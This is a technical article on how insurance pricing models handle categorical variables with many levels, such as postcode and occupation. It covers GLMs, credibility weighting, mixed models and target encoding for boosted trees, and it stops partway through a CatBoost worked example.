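# High-Cardinality Categorical Variables in Insurance Pricing Models: Encoding, Accuracy and Fairness

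## Insurance pricing models and the problem of variables with many categories

An insurance pricing model estimates how much a policy is likely to cost in claims, using what the insurer knows about the policyholder and the thing insured. Some of this information is numerical, such as a driver's age, and the rest is categorical, such as a postcode, an occupation or a car model. A categorical variable can have hundreds or thousands of categories, most with few or no claims. Statisticians call this a high-cardinality categorical variable. Pricing models calculate with numbers, so modellers must first convert the categories into numbers. The method they choose affects how accurate the prices are and which customers pay too much.

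### From claims to a price

An insurer sets the premium when it sells a policy, before it knows what the policy will cost. *Neural networks for insurance pricing with frequency and severity data* (Holvoet, Antonio and Henckaerts, 2023) defines the technical premium as the expected loss on the contract. Actuaries also call this the pure premium, and insurers add expenses and profit to it. In motor, home and similar insurance, actuaries usually estimate claim frequency (the expected number of claims per year of cover) and claim severity (the average cost of a claim), then multiply them to get the pure premium. For example, a driver with an expected 0.05 claims a year and an average claim of 3,000 pounds has a pure premium of 150 pounds.

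Separating frequency from severity is useful because a variable can raise one and lower the other. A higher deductible (the part of each loss that the policyholder pays) removes many small claims, so the insurer pays fewer claims, but the average payment is usually larger.

Claim frequency is the number of claims divided by exposure, which is the amount of insured time, usually measured in policy-years. A policy that starts on 1 October contributes a quarter of a policy-year to that calendar year. Three claims from 60 policy-years and 300 claims from 6,000 policy-years both give a frequency of 0.05, but the second figure is more reliable. Most of the difficulty with postcodes and occupations arises because many of their categories have too little exposure to give a reliable frequency.

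### How a GLM multiplies rating factors

The standard actuarial tool for both parts is the generalised linear model, or GLM. With the usual choice of a logarithmic "link", it has the form

$$\ln(\mu) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \dots + \beta_p x_p$$

where μ is the expected outcome for one policy, the x's are its rating variables, and the β's are coefficients that software estimates from past claims. Taking exponentials of both sides turns the sum into a product:

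$$\mu = e^{\beta_0} \times e^{\beta_1 x_1} \times \dots \times e^{\beta_p x_p}$$

Each variable therefore contributes a factor that multiplies the price. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *Generalized Linear Models for Insurance Rating* (2021), a standard American text, gives an invented model of claim severity with an intercept of 5.8, a coefficient of 0.1 per year of driver age and a coefficient of −0.15 for married drivers. For a married 25-year-old, the predicted severity is a base of $330.30 multiplied by 12.182 for age and 0.861 for marriage, or about $3,464. Insurers like this structure because it cannot produce a negative premium, and because a 10% surcharge for a traffic violation makes more sense than a flat $500 on every policy regardless of its premium.

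A GLM also requires an assumption about how outcomes vary around μ. Actuaries typically assume a Poisson distribution for claim counts and a gamma distribution, which has a long right tail, for claim sizes.

### Measuring fit, and the danger of fitting too well

For claim counts the usual measure of fit is the Poisson deviance. In the form that Holvoet and colleagues use, it is

$$D = \frac{2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left( y_i \ln\frac{y_i}{\hat{y}_i} - (y_i - \hat{y}_i)\right)$$

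where y is the number of claims on policy i and ŷ is the model's prediction, meaning the predicted annual frequency times the exposure. Lower is better, and a perfect prediction for every policy gives zero. When a policy has no claims the logarithmic term counts as zero, and the policy adds twice its predicted count to the sum.

*From GLMs to Comprehensive Insurance Pricing* (Chalk, Deacon and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with four rows. The actual claim counts are 0, 0, 1 and 1, and the model predicts 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Under the formula above, its deviance is 0.367. A model with no variables would predict the average, 0.5, for every row and have a deviance of 0.693. The first model's deviance is 47% lower, and the paper uses this percentage reduction, a "pseudo-R²", as its score.

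In practice, scores are much lower, because whether a given driver crashes in a given year is mostly chance. On simulated motor data, where every driver's true claim frequency was known, even predicting with the true frequencies scored only 0.051, so a score of a few percent can be the best possible.

Deviance has a serious weakness as a guide to building models, because adding a variable never makes it worse on the data used to fit the model. Chalk and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which the model includes a unique identifier for each record and the deviance falls to zero. Each record then has its own coefficient, which reproduces that record's outcome but has no value for pricing next year's customers. This failure is called overfitting, and it occurs when the coefficients fit the noise in past claims (the part due to chance) as well as the signal (the part that will recur).

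The standard protection is to fit the model on a training set, commonly 60% or 70% of the records, and measure its deviance on a separate test set. The choice of split can matter a good deal when location is involved. A single storm damages many houses in the same area, so a random split puts claims from that storm in both sets and makes the model look more accurate than it is. The Casualty Actuarial Society's text recommends testing on different years instead.

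Chalk and colleagues measured the gap on American records of registered aircraft matched to accident reports. They fitted a GLM seven times, each time leaving out a different seventh of the training data. The average score was 0.156 on the records used for fitting and 0.140 on the records left out. The model had only 89 coefficients besides the intercept and no categorical variable with more than 20 categories. When they included variables with more categories, the fitting either ran out of memory or took far too long.

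### One-hot encoding

A categorical variable is one that sorts policies into groups, and its possible values are its levels. "Occupation" is a variable; "roofer" is a level. The traditional way to put such a variable into a model is one-hot encoding, which creates one yes-or-no column for each level. With three occupations it looks like this:

| Occupation | Baker | Nurse | Roofer |
|---|---|---|---|
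| Baker | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Nurse | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Roofer | 0 | 0 | 1 |

An ordinary GLM drops one of the columns, since a policyholder who is neither a nurse nor a roofer must be a baker. The omitted level becomes the base, with a factor of 1, and the coefficients of the other levels are relative to it.

This works well when a variable has few levels and there are plenty of claims. The Casualty Actuarial Society's text gives an example with four vehicle types and sedans as the base. The coefficient for SUVs is 1.23, which makes a factor of 3.421, and the estimate is precise. Vans, the level with the least data, have a coefficient of −0.30, which implies a 26% discount, but the standard error is 0.436. The 95% interval runs from a factor of about 0.3 to about 1.7, so the data are consistent with either a discount or a surcharge. Nearly every level of a postcode variable has similarly sparse data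 and an imprecise estimate.

### What goes wrong with thousands of levels

The cardinality of a categorical variable is its number of levels. Chalk and colleagues call it high only when the variable has so many levels, given the size of the dataset, that the estimates become unreliable or the computation unwieldy. There is no fixed threshold. A national motor insurer may have enough data to estimate the effects of fifty regions, but a small yacht insurer may have far too little.

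One-hot encoding can take a lot of memory. In the aircraft data, 84 one-hot columns over two million rows took up 900 megabytes. The same data include 16,304 cities and more than 40,000 makes of aircraft. At the same rate per column, the cities alone would need about 175 gigabytes. Memory is probably the lesser problem, though, because software can store only the ones. This cut the 900 megabytes to 90, and the number of ones does not grow with the number of levels, since each row has a single one per variable. Chalk and colleagues remark that if one-hot encoding predicted well, modellers would find a way round the memory requirements.

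Sparse data are a harder problem. With two million rows and 40,000 makes, each make has at most 50 rows on average. At an accident rate of about 0.46% a year, that is roughly a quarter of an accident per make, so most makes will have had none. An ordinary GLM fits each level's coefficient to that level's own data, however little there is, so it predicts an accident frequency of zero for a make without accidents. Even in the 89-coefficient model, one category of registered owner received a coefficient of −12.756, which multiplies the predicted accident rate by about three millionths.

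Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 postcodes, with 20 policy-years in each, and the true claim frequency is 5% everywhere. The expected number of claims in each postcode is then one. Under a Poisson distribution, about 368 postcodes will have no claims, and the GLM will set their price at zero. About 264 will have two or more claims, and the GLM will charge their residents at least double the correct price. These differences are due to chance, but the postcode variable would seem to explain a great deal of the variation in the training data.

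Large datasets alone do not solve this problem, because levels are rarely of equal size. *Machine Learning with High-Cardinality Categorical Features in Actuarial Applications* (Avanzi, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) cites New York State's workers' compensation scheme, which recorded four million claims between 2000 and 2022. Its cause-of-injury variable has 78 levels. Lifting, the most common cause, accounts for more than 200,000 claims, or about 5%. The ten least common causes, such as gunshots and rail crashes, account for fewer than 1,000 claims, or 0.025%.

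Cause alone also predicts cost poorly, since a fall can end in a bruise or a broken spine. An insurer learns the cause only after the injury, so it can use this variable to predict what a claim will cost but not to price a new policy. It could combine cause with the nature of the injury or the part of the body, each of which has 57 levels. Adding just one of them yields 78 × 57 = 4,446 categories, which Avanzi and colleagues call clearly infeasible for one-hot encoding. Combining all three would yield 253,422 categories with an average of about 16 claims each, and the claims are not spread evenly.

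One-hot encoding also discards information about how the levels relate. Any two rows of the occupation table differ in two places, as would any two rows in a table of ten thousand postcodes. Two adjacent streets are therefore as far apart in this representation as two towns at opposite ends of the country. Claims in one street do not improve the estimate for the next, even though each street has so few claims that the extra information would help.

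### Why insurers keep these variables

Insurers are reluctant to use the simplest solutions, leaving the variable out or merging its levels into a few large groups, because the levels differ in risk. Shi (2026), in *Graph-Based Embedding for Categorical Features in Actuarial Applications*, argues that nearby areas tend to share socioeconomic conditions, infrastructure and environment, and so may have similar risks. A postcode therefore stands in for several causes of risk that the insurer's data doesn't otherwise record. Occupation works in a similar way in commercial insurance. For example, a restaurant's fire risk differs from a clothes shop's because the restaurant cooks all day. A vehicle's model reflects its power, its repair costs and, to some extent, the sort of person who buys it.

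Some makers in the aircraft data have enough exposure to show that such differences can be real. Socata and Learjet each have around 4,000 aircraft-years. Socata's raw accident rate is 6.6 per thousand aircraft-years and Learjet's is 1.5, and the gap stays wide whichever part of the data Chalk and colleagues leave out. An insurer that charged both the same would face adverse selection, because it would overcharge Learjet owners and lose them to a competitor with better prices, while Socata owners stayed and made claims.

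However, merging levels can discard useful information. The Casualty Actuarial Society's text notes that an insurer may have hundreds of thousands of territories, and that grouping them into a manageable number loses a great deal of signal. It recommends modeling territory separately and including the result in the GLM as a fixed term.

The gain is not guaranteed, however. When Chalk and colleagues found a workable way to add make and model to their aircraft GLM, its score on left-out data rose only from 0.150 to 0.151. They had hoped for a much larger improvement, but report that in their experience, treating such variables properly normally helps. The Casualty Actuarial Society evidently considers this skill useful, since it commissioned their monograph for one of its professional exams, starting with the October 2026 sitting.

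Estimating every level separately (no pooling) overfits, while ignoring the levels (complete pooling) discards real differences. Most of the better methods fall between these extremes and use shrinkage, which pulls the estimate for a level with little data towards a wider average.

Postcode and occupation are correlated with ethnicity, sex and other protected characteristics, which are traits on which the law restricts differences in treatment. A model that does not include ethnicity can therefore still produce prices that depend on it, because postcode or occupation acts as a proxy. This is called proxy discrimination. More accurate estimates for each postcode do not remove the problem and may make it worse.

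## Pooling small categories: credibility weights and random effects

Partial pooling, or shrinkage, falls between leaving the postcode variable out (complete pooling) and estimating each postcode from its own claims alone (no pooling). It pulls each postcode's own result towards the average, strongly where there is little exposure and hardly at all where there is a lot. For more than a century, actuaries have been working on how strong that pull should be.

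### The credibility formula

Schirmacher (2025), in *Practical Mixed Models for Actuaries*, traces credibility theory to a 1914 paper by A. H. Mowbray, who asked how large a payroll had to be to give a dependable pure premium. American insurers came to answer such questions with a weighted average, setting the new rate at Z times the group's own experience plus (1 − Z) times a rate from wider data. The credibility weight Z lies between 0 and 1 and rises with the volume of the group's data.

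Bühlmann (1965), in *Experience Rating and Credibility*, reported that the credibility formula worked very well in the United States and that many actuaries had tried to prove it from more general principles. He then gave a short proof that makes no assumption about the shape of any distribution. In 1970 he and Straub extended the result to groups with different amounts of data, which is the version required for postcodes and occupations.

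The derivation takes a few lines. The notation here follows Ohlsson (2006), in *Credibility estimators in multiplicative models*. Let V_j be the true claim frequency of postcode j. These true frequencies have mean μ and variance τ², the between-level variance. The insurer never observes V_j. It observes the raw rate Ȳ_j, which is the number of claims divided by the exposure w_j. The raw rate is right on average, but chance gives it a variance of σ²/w_j, where σ² is the within-level variance for one policy-year. The estimate is a weighted average of the raw rate and the overall mean:

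$$\hat V_j = Z_j \bar Y_j + (1-Z_j)\,\mu$$

Its error is Z_j(Ȳ_j − V_j) + (1 − Z_j)(μ − V_j). The two terms are uncorrelated, so the expected squared error is

$$Z_j^2\,\frac{\sigma^2}{w_j} + (1-Z_j)^2\,\tau^2$$

A larger Z lets more chance into the price, and a smaller Z ignores more of the real difference between this postcode and the rest. Setting the derivative to zero gives Z_jσ²/w_j = (1 − Z_j)τ², and therefore

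$$Z_j = \frac{w_j}{w_j + k}, \qquad k = \frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2}$$

The constant k is the amount of exposure at which a level's own experience gets half the weight. It is large when claims are noisy or when the levels hardly differ. If the levels don't differ at all, τ² is zero, k is infinite and every Z is zero, which is complete pooling. That would be right for the thousand identical postcodes in the earlier example, however much their raw rates differed. As τ² grows without limit, every Z approaches one and the estimates approach those with no pooling.

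Suppose the average claim frequency is 0.10 and k is 250 policy-years.

| | Small postcode | Large postcode |
|---|---|---|
| Policy-years | 20 | 5,000 |
| Claims | 4 | 600 |
| Raw rate | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Z | 20/270 = 0.074 | 5,000/5,250 = 0.952 |
| Estimate | 0.107 | 0.119 |

The small postcode's raw rate is double the average, but its estimate is only 7% above average. The large postcode's raw rate is 20% above average and its estimate is only slightly lower, so it has the higher price despite its much lower raw rate.

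Under a Poisson distribution the within-level variance equals the mean, 0.10, so τ² is 0.10/250 = 0.0004. The true postcode frequencies therefore have a standard deviation of 0.02. Chance alone produces a standard deviation of about 0.07 in a raw rate from 20 policy-years, more than three times the spread of the true frequencies. With 5,000 policy-years, it falls to about 0.0045.

Adding 250 policy-years of average experience, with 25 claims, to every postcode's record is a quicker way to get the same answers. The small postcode then has 29 claims in 270 policy-years, and the large one has 625 in 5,250. A postcode with 20 policy-years and no claims gets a prediction of 25/270, or 0.093 claims per policy-year, where a one-hot GLM would predict zero. Shrinkage therefore lowers prices in small postcodes with bad records and raises them in small postcodes with good ones.

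### Estimating the two variances

In 1965 Bühlmann noted that nobody had yet tackled estimating the two variances from data. Actuaries now use subtraction. Schirmacher illustrates this with three risk classes observed over four years, with average claims costs of 650, 750 and 850. The yearly figures vary around their own class average with a variance of 6,250. The three averages have a variance of 10,000, but this overstates the real differences because each average comes from only four noisy years. Subtracting the part due to chance, 6,250/4 = 1,562.5, leaves 8,437.5 as the estimate of τ². Z is then 0.844, and the three estimates become 665.6, 750 and 834.4.

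When exposures differ, the same idea gives

$$\hat\tau^2 = \frac{\sum_j w_j(\bar Y_j - \bar Y)^2 - (J-1)\,\hat\sigma^2}{w - \sum_j w_j^2/w}$$

where J is the number of levels, w is the total exposure and Ȳ is the overall average weighted by exposure. The levels then shrink towards a slightly different average, in which each level's weight is its Z. No Z can exceed one, so a single enormous level cannot dominate the target for all the others.

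The insurer has to estimate only μ, σ² and τ², whether the variable has three levels or ten thousand. Having many levels helps to estimate τ², since each one is another observation of how much levels differ. Schirmacher simulated 100 classes over five years with true variances of 100 within classes and 64 between them, and estimated them as 104.6 and 61.0.

The subtraction can also produce a negative number, although a variance cannot be negative. Most practitioners then set τ² to zero, which pools all the levels. A negative estimate can occur by chance when there are few levels, even if they differ. Campo and Antonio (2023), in *On clustering levels of a hierarchical categorical risk factor*, name low variability and a wrongly specified hierarchy as two other causes. They also point out that some levels may carry the same risk. Merging those levels gives each group more data and makes such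 estimation failures less likely.

### Combining credibility with other rating variables

A postcode may have a high raw rate because many young drivers live there, which the age variable already accounts for. Ohlsson's solution is a multiplicative model in which the expected frequency is μ × γ × U, where γ is the product of the policy's ordinary rating factors and U is the factor for the policy's level of the high-cardinality variable, with an average of 1 across levels. For claim frequency, the ratio of actual claims to the claims predicted by the ordinary factors replaces the raw rate. The model also weights each policy-year in proportion to γ, so a year of insuring a risky driver counts for more than a year of insuring a safe one.

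The two sets of factors depend on each other, so Ohlsson estimates them in turn:

1. Set U to 1 for every level.
2. Fit a GLM for the ordinary variables, treating the current values of U as fixed multipliers.
3. Estimate σ² and τ², and set each U to Z × (actual claims ÷ expected claims) + (1 − Z).
4. Go back to step 2 with the new values of U, and stop when they settle, usually after three to five rounds.

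He applied this to car models at the Swedish insurer Länsförsäkringar. Sweden had roughly 2,500 car models, most with too few claims to rate separately. The table gives some of his results for claim frequency.

| Policy-years | Actual ÷ expected claims | Z | Factor U |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41,275 | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.74 |
| 803 | 2.08 | 0.88 | 1.95 |
| 181 | 1.38 | 0.58 | 1.22 |
| 7 | 2.39 | 0.05 | 1.07 |
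| 7 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.96 |

These weights imply a k of very roughly 130 policy-years. Across all car models, the factors ranged from about 0.4 to 1.9, so the choice of car mattered a good deal even after shrinkage. The modeller doesn't need to decide which cars have enough data for their own coefficient, because the estimate approaches that of an ordinary GLM as Z approaches 1. Ohlsson did not test the factors on later claims, so his results show how the method behaves but not how much accuracy it adds.

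### Generalised linear mixed models

Statisticians arrive at partial pooling through regression. A generalised linear mixed model, or GLMM, is a GLM with one extra term:

$$\ln(\mu_i) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_{i1} + \dots + \beta_p x_{ip} + u_{j[i]}, \qquad u_j \sim N(0, \sigma_u^2)$$

Here j[i] is the level that policy i belongs to. The β's are fixed effects, like the coefficients in a GLM, and u_j is a random effect, the deviation of level j from the average on the log scale. Given the random effects, claim counts can still follow a Poisson distribution and claim sizes a gamma distribution. The software estimates one variance, σ_u², instead of thousands of free coefficients, and then predicts each u_j from that variance and the level's claims.

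For many years, actuaries developed credibility theory and statisticians developed mixed models with little contact between them. Schirmacher credits Frees and colleagues with showing in 1999 that some credibility models are special cases of the linear mixed model. Antonio and Beirlant (2007), in *Actuarial statistics with generalized linear mixed models*, extended this connection to the GLMs that insurers use for pricing. An ordinary GLM treats all observations as independent, but insurers often have several years of records on the same risk. Antonio and Beirlant therefore presented the classical credibility models and more general pricing regressions as GLMMs, and explained how to fit them by both likelihood and Bayesian methods. Actuaries could then fit these models with standard statistical software and use its tests and diagnostics.

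With normal errors and no log link, the mixed model reproduces the Bühlmann–Straub formula exactly. The formula cannot be derived this way with a log link, so Klinker (2011), in *Generalized Linear Mixed Models for Ratemaking*, checked whether the pattern held in data from ISO, an American insurance data company. He fitted a twelve-level class variable as a fixed effect and then as a random effect, and measured how far each class's factor moved towards the average. The factor for the smallest class, with $15 million of expected losses, moved from 0.78 to 0.88, which implies a Z of 0.55. The largest class, with $665 million, had an implied Z of 0.98. A curve of the form w/(w + k) fitted the twelve points well with k at $10.8 million, and a separate calculation from the GLMM's variance estimates gave $11.5 million. One class had an implied Z of 1.05, above the maximum of 1 for a credibility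 weight, because its factor was so close to the average that tiny errors distorted the ratio. The agreement is close, but the test covered only twelve classes in one line of business.

### How σ_u² sets the shrinkage

The mechanism is easiest to see as a penalty. Richman and Wüthrich (2024), in *High-cardinality categorical covariates in network regressions*, show that a normal distribution for the random effects amounts to ridge regularisation, a standard technique that penalises large coefficients. For a single level with C actual claims and E expected claims, the software picks the u that maximises

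$$C\,u - E\,e^{u} - \frac{u^2}{2\sigma_u^2}$$

The first two terms come from the Poisson distribution and grow with the amount of data. The penalty has the same formula for every level, so it dominates when a level has few claims and hardly matters when it has many.

This example uses the same two postcodes, with the base frequency held at 0.10 and σ_u at 0.2. The small postcode has 4 actual claims and 2 expected. Without the penalty, its u would be ln 2, or 0.69. With the penalty, u is 0.074 and the estimated frequency is 0.108, compared with 0.107 from the credibility formula. The large postcode has 600 actual claims and 500 expected. With the penalty, its u is 0.175 and the estimated frequency is 0.119, which is also what the credibility formula gave.

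For Poisson claims, the matching credibility constant is k = 1/(μ(e^{σ_u²} − 1)). At an average frequency of 0.10 it works out as follows:

| σ_u | k, in policy-years | Z with 20 policy-years | Z with 5,000 policy-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 995 | 0.02 | 0.83 |
| 0.2 | 245 | 0.08 | 0.95 |
| 0.4 | 58 | 0.26 | 0.99 |

An error in σ_u therefore matters most for small levels. Across the three rows, the estimate for the large postcode stays between 0.117 and 0.120, while the estimate for the small postcode goes from 0.102 to 0.126.

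The random effect can also be combined with a model more flexible than a weighted sum. GLMMNet, by Avanzi and colleagues, combines it with a neural network, and GPBoost combines it with decision trees. Mixed-model target encoding instead passes the shrunken estimates to a separate model as an ordinary numerical variable.

### Levels with no data

A one-hot GLM has no coefficient for a car model that came on the market last week. Antonio and Zhang (2013) point out in *Linear mixed models for predictive modelling in actuarial science* that a mixed model can still make a prediction for it, because the new level comes from the same distribution as the others and its expected deviation is zero. In Ohlsson's version, the new car gets a factor of 1.

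With a log link, setting u to zero gives the frequency of the median level, and the mean across levels is higher by a factor of e^{σ_u²/2}. The gap is 2% when σ_u is 0.2. When σ_u is 0.5, it is 13%, which is enough to underprice new levels as a group. Ohlsson's factors avoid this problem because they have a mean of 1 by construction.

Because a factor of 1 is a poor guess for a sports car, Ohlsson added technical variables such as weight, engine power and body type to the GLM, so that the random effect covers only the variation they don't explain. This lowered the overall factor from 0.96 to 0.55 for one car with 7 policy-years and no claims, but only changed it from 0.74 to 0.75 for the car with 41,275 policy-years. A mixed model can estimate an effect for engine power as well as a separate effect for every car model, which an ordinary GLM cannot do because the car model already determines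 the power. Random effects can also be nested, so that the estimate for a new Volvo starts from the average for Volvos.

### When the assumptions fail

Statisticians usually justify random effects by treating the levels as a sample from a larger population, such as the test centres in a drug trial. Klinker observes that actuaries rarely have this reason, because the territories they want to price are normally all in the data already. They use random effects for the shrinkage. This is sensible, but how well the shrinkage works depends on how well the assumed distribution fits the level effects.

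Bühlmann's formula gives the best estimate that is linear in the observed claims, even when the effects are not normal, but the best linear estimate can still be poor. Suppose 99% of occupations have a claim frequency of 0.098 and 1% have a frequency of 0.30. The mean is still 0.10 and τ² is still almost exactly 0.0004, so k remains about 250. An occupation with 30 claims in 100 policy-years almost certainly belongs to the high-frequency 1%, so its price should be close to 0.30. The credibility estimate is 0.157, and a GLMM with σ_u at 0.2 gives about 0.17. Both are too low by nearly half, because a single variance cannot describe a population in which nearly every level is the same and a few are far from the rest.

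Nelder and Verrall (1997), in *Credibility theory and generalized linear models*, use a wider class of models in which the random effects need not be normal. Choosing the right distribution is harder than fitting it, because most levels have too little data to show its shape.

Correlation between the level effects and the other rating variables is probably the more common problem in insurance. The standard GLMM treats u_j as unrelated to the x's, yet young drivers may well cluster in postcodes that are dangerous for everyone. Suppose half of the exposure is in quiet postcodes with a frequency of 0.08 and half in busy ones with 0.12, and that age has no effect. Young drivers make up 20% of the exposure in quiet postcodes and 60% in busy ones. A model without postcode estimates a frequency of 0.110 for young drivers and 0.093 for older ones, so it surcharges young drivers by 18% because of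 where they live.

One-hot encoding removes this bias because it compares young and older drivers within the same postcode. Partial pooling removes only part of it. In a linear version of the model with k at 250, about 6% of the false gap between young and older drivers remains if each postcode has 5,000 policy-years, but about 94% remains if each has 20. With so little data, shrinkage removes most of the postcode effect, and the age coefficient picks up the postcode differences that are left unexplained. Ohlsson's alternating procedure has the same weakness, since it keeps the factors for small levels near 1 in every round. Young drivers in quiet postcodes then pay too much and older drivers in busy ones too little, even though the total premium is right.

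A standard remedy in econometrics is to add each postcode's share of young drivers to the model as a separate variable. In the example, this brings the age coefficient back to zero, because the new variable absorbs the difference between busy and quiet postcodes. The remedy corrects only for the correlations that the modeller thinks to add variables for.

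## Encoding categories for tree-based models

In a GLM or a mixed model, the modeller has to specify any interaction between variables, such as a surcharge for young drivers that applies only to powerful cars. Tree-based models find such interactions in the data. Unlike GLMs and mixed models, they also use only the order of the encoded levels, not the distances between them, because each split compares a value with a threshold.

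### How trees split and how boosting adds them

A decision tree divides policies into groups through a series of yes-or-no conditions, such as "driver age above 25". The software tries the possible thresholds on each variable and keeps the one that most reduces the error, which for claim counts is usually the Poisson deviance. It then splits each of the two groups in the same way, and stops when a group becomes too small or further splits reduce the error too little. Each final group, or leaf, gets a single predicted value.

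A single small tree is a crude model, so gradient boosting adds up hundreds of them. It starts from a constant prediction and calculates, for each policy, the direction in which the prediction should move to reduce the error. For Poisson claim counts with a log link, this is the actual number of claims minus the predicted number. A new tree then fits these differences, and the model adds a fraction of it:

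$$F_t(x) = F_{t-1}(x) + \alpha\,h_t(x)$$

Here F_t is the prediction on the log scale after t trees, h_t is the new tree and α is the step size, often 0.1 or less.

### What a tree does with each encoding

This invented example has four occupations, and every policy lasts one year. Actors and couriers claim four times as often as bakers and dentists.

| Occupation | Policies | Claims | Integer code | Frequency code | Hash column | Target code |
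|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | 50 | 10 | 1 | 50 | 1 | 0.20 |
| Baker | 400 | 20 | 2 | 400 | 2 | 0.05 |
| Courier | 200 | 40 | 3 | 200 | 2 | 0.20 |
| Dentist | 200 | 10 | 4 | 200 | 3 | 0.05 |

With one-hot columns, each split isolates one level from all the rest. Separating the two risky occupations takes only two splits, but separating the 100 most dangerous of 1,000 postcodes takes 100. Each of those 100 splits isolates only about 0.1% of the policies, so it reduces the total error very little, and the tree will usually split on another variable instead. The *Features* page in the documentation for LightGBM, a widely used boosting library, warns that trees built on such columns tend to be unbalanced and have to grow very deep. By default, LightGBM also requires roughly 20 rows in each leaf, so a tree can't isolate a postcode with fewer policies than that.

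Integer encoding numbers the levels in an arbitrary order, here alphabetical. Each split can only cut that order in two, so the tree needs three splits to separate the risky occupations from the safe ones. Pargent, Pfisterer and colleagues (2022), in *Regularized target encoding outperforms traditional methods in supervised machine learning*, consider integer codes acceptable only for tree-based models, which can separate every level with enough splits. A GLM would instead fit a straight line through the codes 1 to 4.

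Frequency encoding replaces each level with the number of times it occurs. If couriers and dentists each occur 200 times, both are encoded as 200, and the tree cannot separate them by occupation. The method helps only if a level's frequency is related to its risk, as it might be for rare and exotic cars.

Hashing assigns each level to one of a limited number of columns by applying a fixed formula to its name. In the example, bakers and couriers share a column, which has 60 claims from 600 policies. The tree therefore gives both a frequency of 0.10, which is double the bakers' true rate and half the couriers'. Adding columns reduces these collisions but brings more of the problems of one-hot encoding.

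Target encoding replaces each level with its average outcome, so a single split at 0.10 separates the risky occupations from the safe ones. Prokhorenkova, Gusev and colleagues (2017) point out in *CatBoost* that, for the usual error measures, no other division of the levels into two groups fits the training data better than the best threshold on this average. But the encoding loses information. Actors and couriers have the same code, so the tree cannot separate them even if, say, only the couriers are riskier in cities. The CatBoost library, developed at Yandex, recovers some of this information by combining categorical variables as it grows each tree, so that "courier in London" becomes its own level. These combined levels have even less data than the original ones.

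### How target encoding leaks the outcome

Target encoding uses the claims to build a rating variable, which the model then uses to predict the same claims. This is target leakage, and it is clearest when every policy has its own level. Suppose a modeller target-encodes the policy number for 100 policies, ten of which had a claim. Each policy's code is its own outcome, 0 or 1, so one split at 0.5 predicts the training data perfectly. New policy numbers have no claims history. If the modeller gives new policies the overall average of 0.1 as their code, they all fall below 0.5, and the model predicts no claim for any of them.

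The same thing happens to postcodes, though less severely. In the earlier example, 1,000 postcodes all have a true frequency of 5%. One split on the target code separates the 368 or so that have no claims by chance from the other 632, whose recorded frequency is 7.9%. Next year both groups will have a frequency of 5%.

The leaked variable also displaces useful ones, because it seems to explain so much that the software splits on it first. Prokhorenkova and colleagues found that target encoding without protection against leakage gave a log loss (an error measure for yes-or-no outcomes) 12% to 57% higher than CatBoost's own method did on seven of eight datasets.

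### Smoothing towards the mean

Micci-Barreca (2001), in *A preprocessing scheme for high-cardinality categorical attributes in classification and prediction problems*, gave an early formal account of target encoding, and it already included shrinkage. The code for a level with C claims from n policies becomes

$$\hat{x} = \frac{C + a\,p}{n + a}$$

where p is the prior, usually the overall average, and a is its weight, counted in policies. This is the credibility formula with a in place of k. The 2001 paper also covers hierarchies such as ZIP codes, where a small area can borrow from the larger one that contains it. A modeller can choose a by trial and error. The target encoder in scikit-learn, a standard Python library, estimates the amount of shrinkage from the data unless the user sets it, as scikit-learn's *TargetEncoder* page explains.

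Smoothing helps a tree when levels differ in size, because it changes their order. In the earlier credibility example, smoothing moved the small postcode from above the large one to below it. A split can no longer group the small postcode with postcodes with a long record of bad claims.

Smoothing doesn't change a tree's best split when all levels are the same size, because every code moves towards the mean by the same proportion and the order stays the same. With p = 0.1 and a = 1, the policy-number codes become 0.05 for policies without a claim and 0.55 for those with one. With a = 1,000, they become 0.0999 and 0.1009, and a threshold between them still predicts the training data perfectly. Smoothing therefore reduces noise in the averages but leaves each policy's own outcome in its code.

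### Out-of-fold encoding

The obvious remedy is to calculate each policy's code from other policies. The simplest version calculates the codes from one part of the data and fits the trees to another. This stops the leak but leaves less data for both the codes and the trees.

Leave-one-out encoding uses more of the data, since it calculates each policy's code from all the others, but the code can still reveal whether the policy had a claim. Suppose ten of 100 policies had a claim and all 100 belong to one level, which therefore contains no information. With p = 0.1 and a = 1, a policy with a claim gets (9 + 0.1)/(99 + 1) = 0.091, because the formula leaves out its own claim. A policy without one gets 0.101. A split at 0.096 again predicts the training data perfectly, with the low code now marking the claims. New policies get 10.1/101 = 0.100, so the model predicts no claim for any of them.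 Leave-one-out encoding therefore fails for large levels as well as small ones. On the one dataset where all the levels were common, Prokhorenkova and colleagues found that it did worse than no protection.

Out-of-fold encoding is a compromise:

1. Divide the training policies at random into, say, five folds.
2. Encode the policies in each fold with averages from the other four.
3. Train the trees on these codes.
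4. For new policies, use averages from the whole training set.

All policies from one postcode in one fold now share a code, so the tree cannot use it to tell them apart. A trace of the leave-one-out problem remains, because a fold with more claims gets a lower code. If a fold of 20 policies contains four of the postcode's ten claims, its raw code is 6/80 = 0.075, while a fold with no claims gets 10/80 = 0.125. A tree can exploit this only weakly, since the postcode has just five codes.

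Scikit-learn uses five folds by default, but only if the user calls the function that fits the encoder and transforms the training data in one step. Fitting first and transforming afterwards produces the leaking version, which the documentation warns against.

Random folds have the same weakness as random test sets, because a house's code can include its neighbours' claims from the same storm. Using calendar years as folds avoids this.

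### Encoding with a mixed model

A generalised linear mixed model can also supply the codes. Pargent and colleagues fit one with an overall intercept and a random effect for each level, and use the estimate for each level as its code. The mixed model estimates the amount of shrinkage, so the modeller doesn't have to refit the tree model with different values of a. They combine this with folds. If there are five, the software fits five mixed models to produce the training codes and a sixth, on all the data, to produce codes for new policies. Shrunken target codes of this kind did best in their benchmark.

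Their software handles numerical outcomes and classes, so an insurer modelling claim counts would need the Poisson version from the previous section. Their mixed model also contains no other rating variables, so a postcode with many young drivers gets a high code partly because of the drivers' age. The trees can correct for this to some extent because they also use age as a variable, but adding age to the mixed model deals with it more directly.

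### CatBoost's ordered statistics

CatBoost puts the training policies in a random order and treats this order as if it were time. It then encodes each policy using only the earlier policies in the same level:

$$\hat{x}_k = \frac{\sum_{j \text{ before } k} y_j + a\,p}{n_k + a}$$

The sum is over the outcomes of those earlier policies, and n_k is the number of those policies. Suppose a level has three policies with outcomes 0, 1 and 0, in that order, and the prior is 0.1 with a weight of 1.

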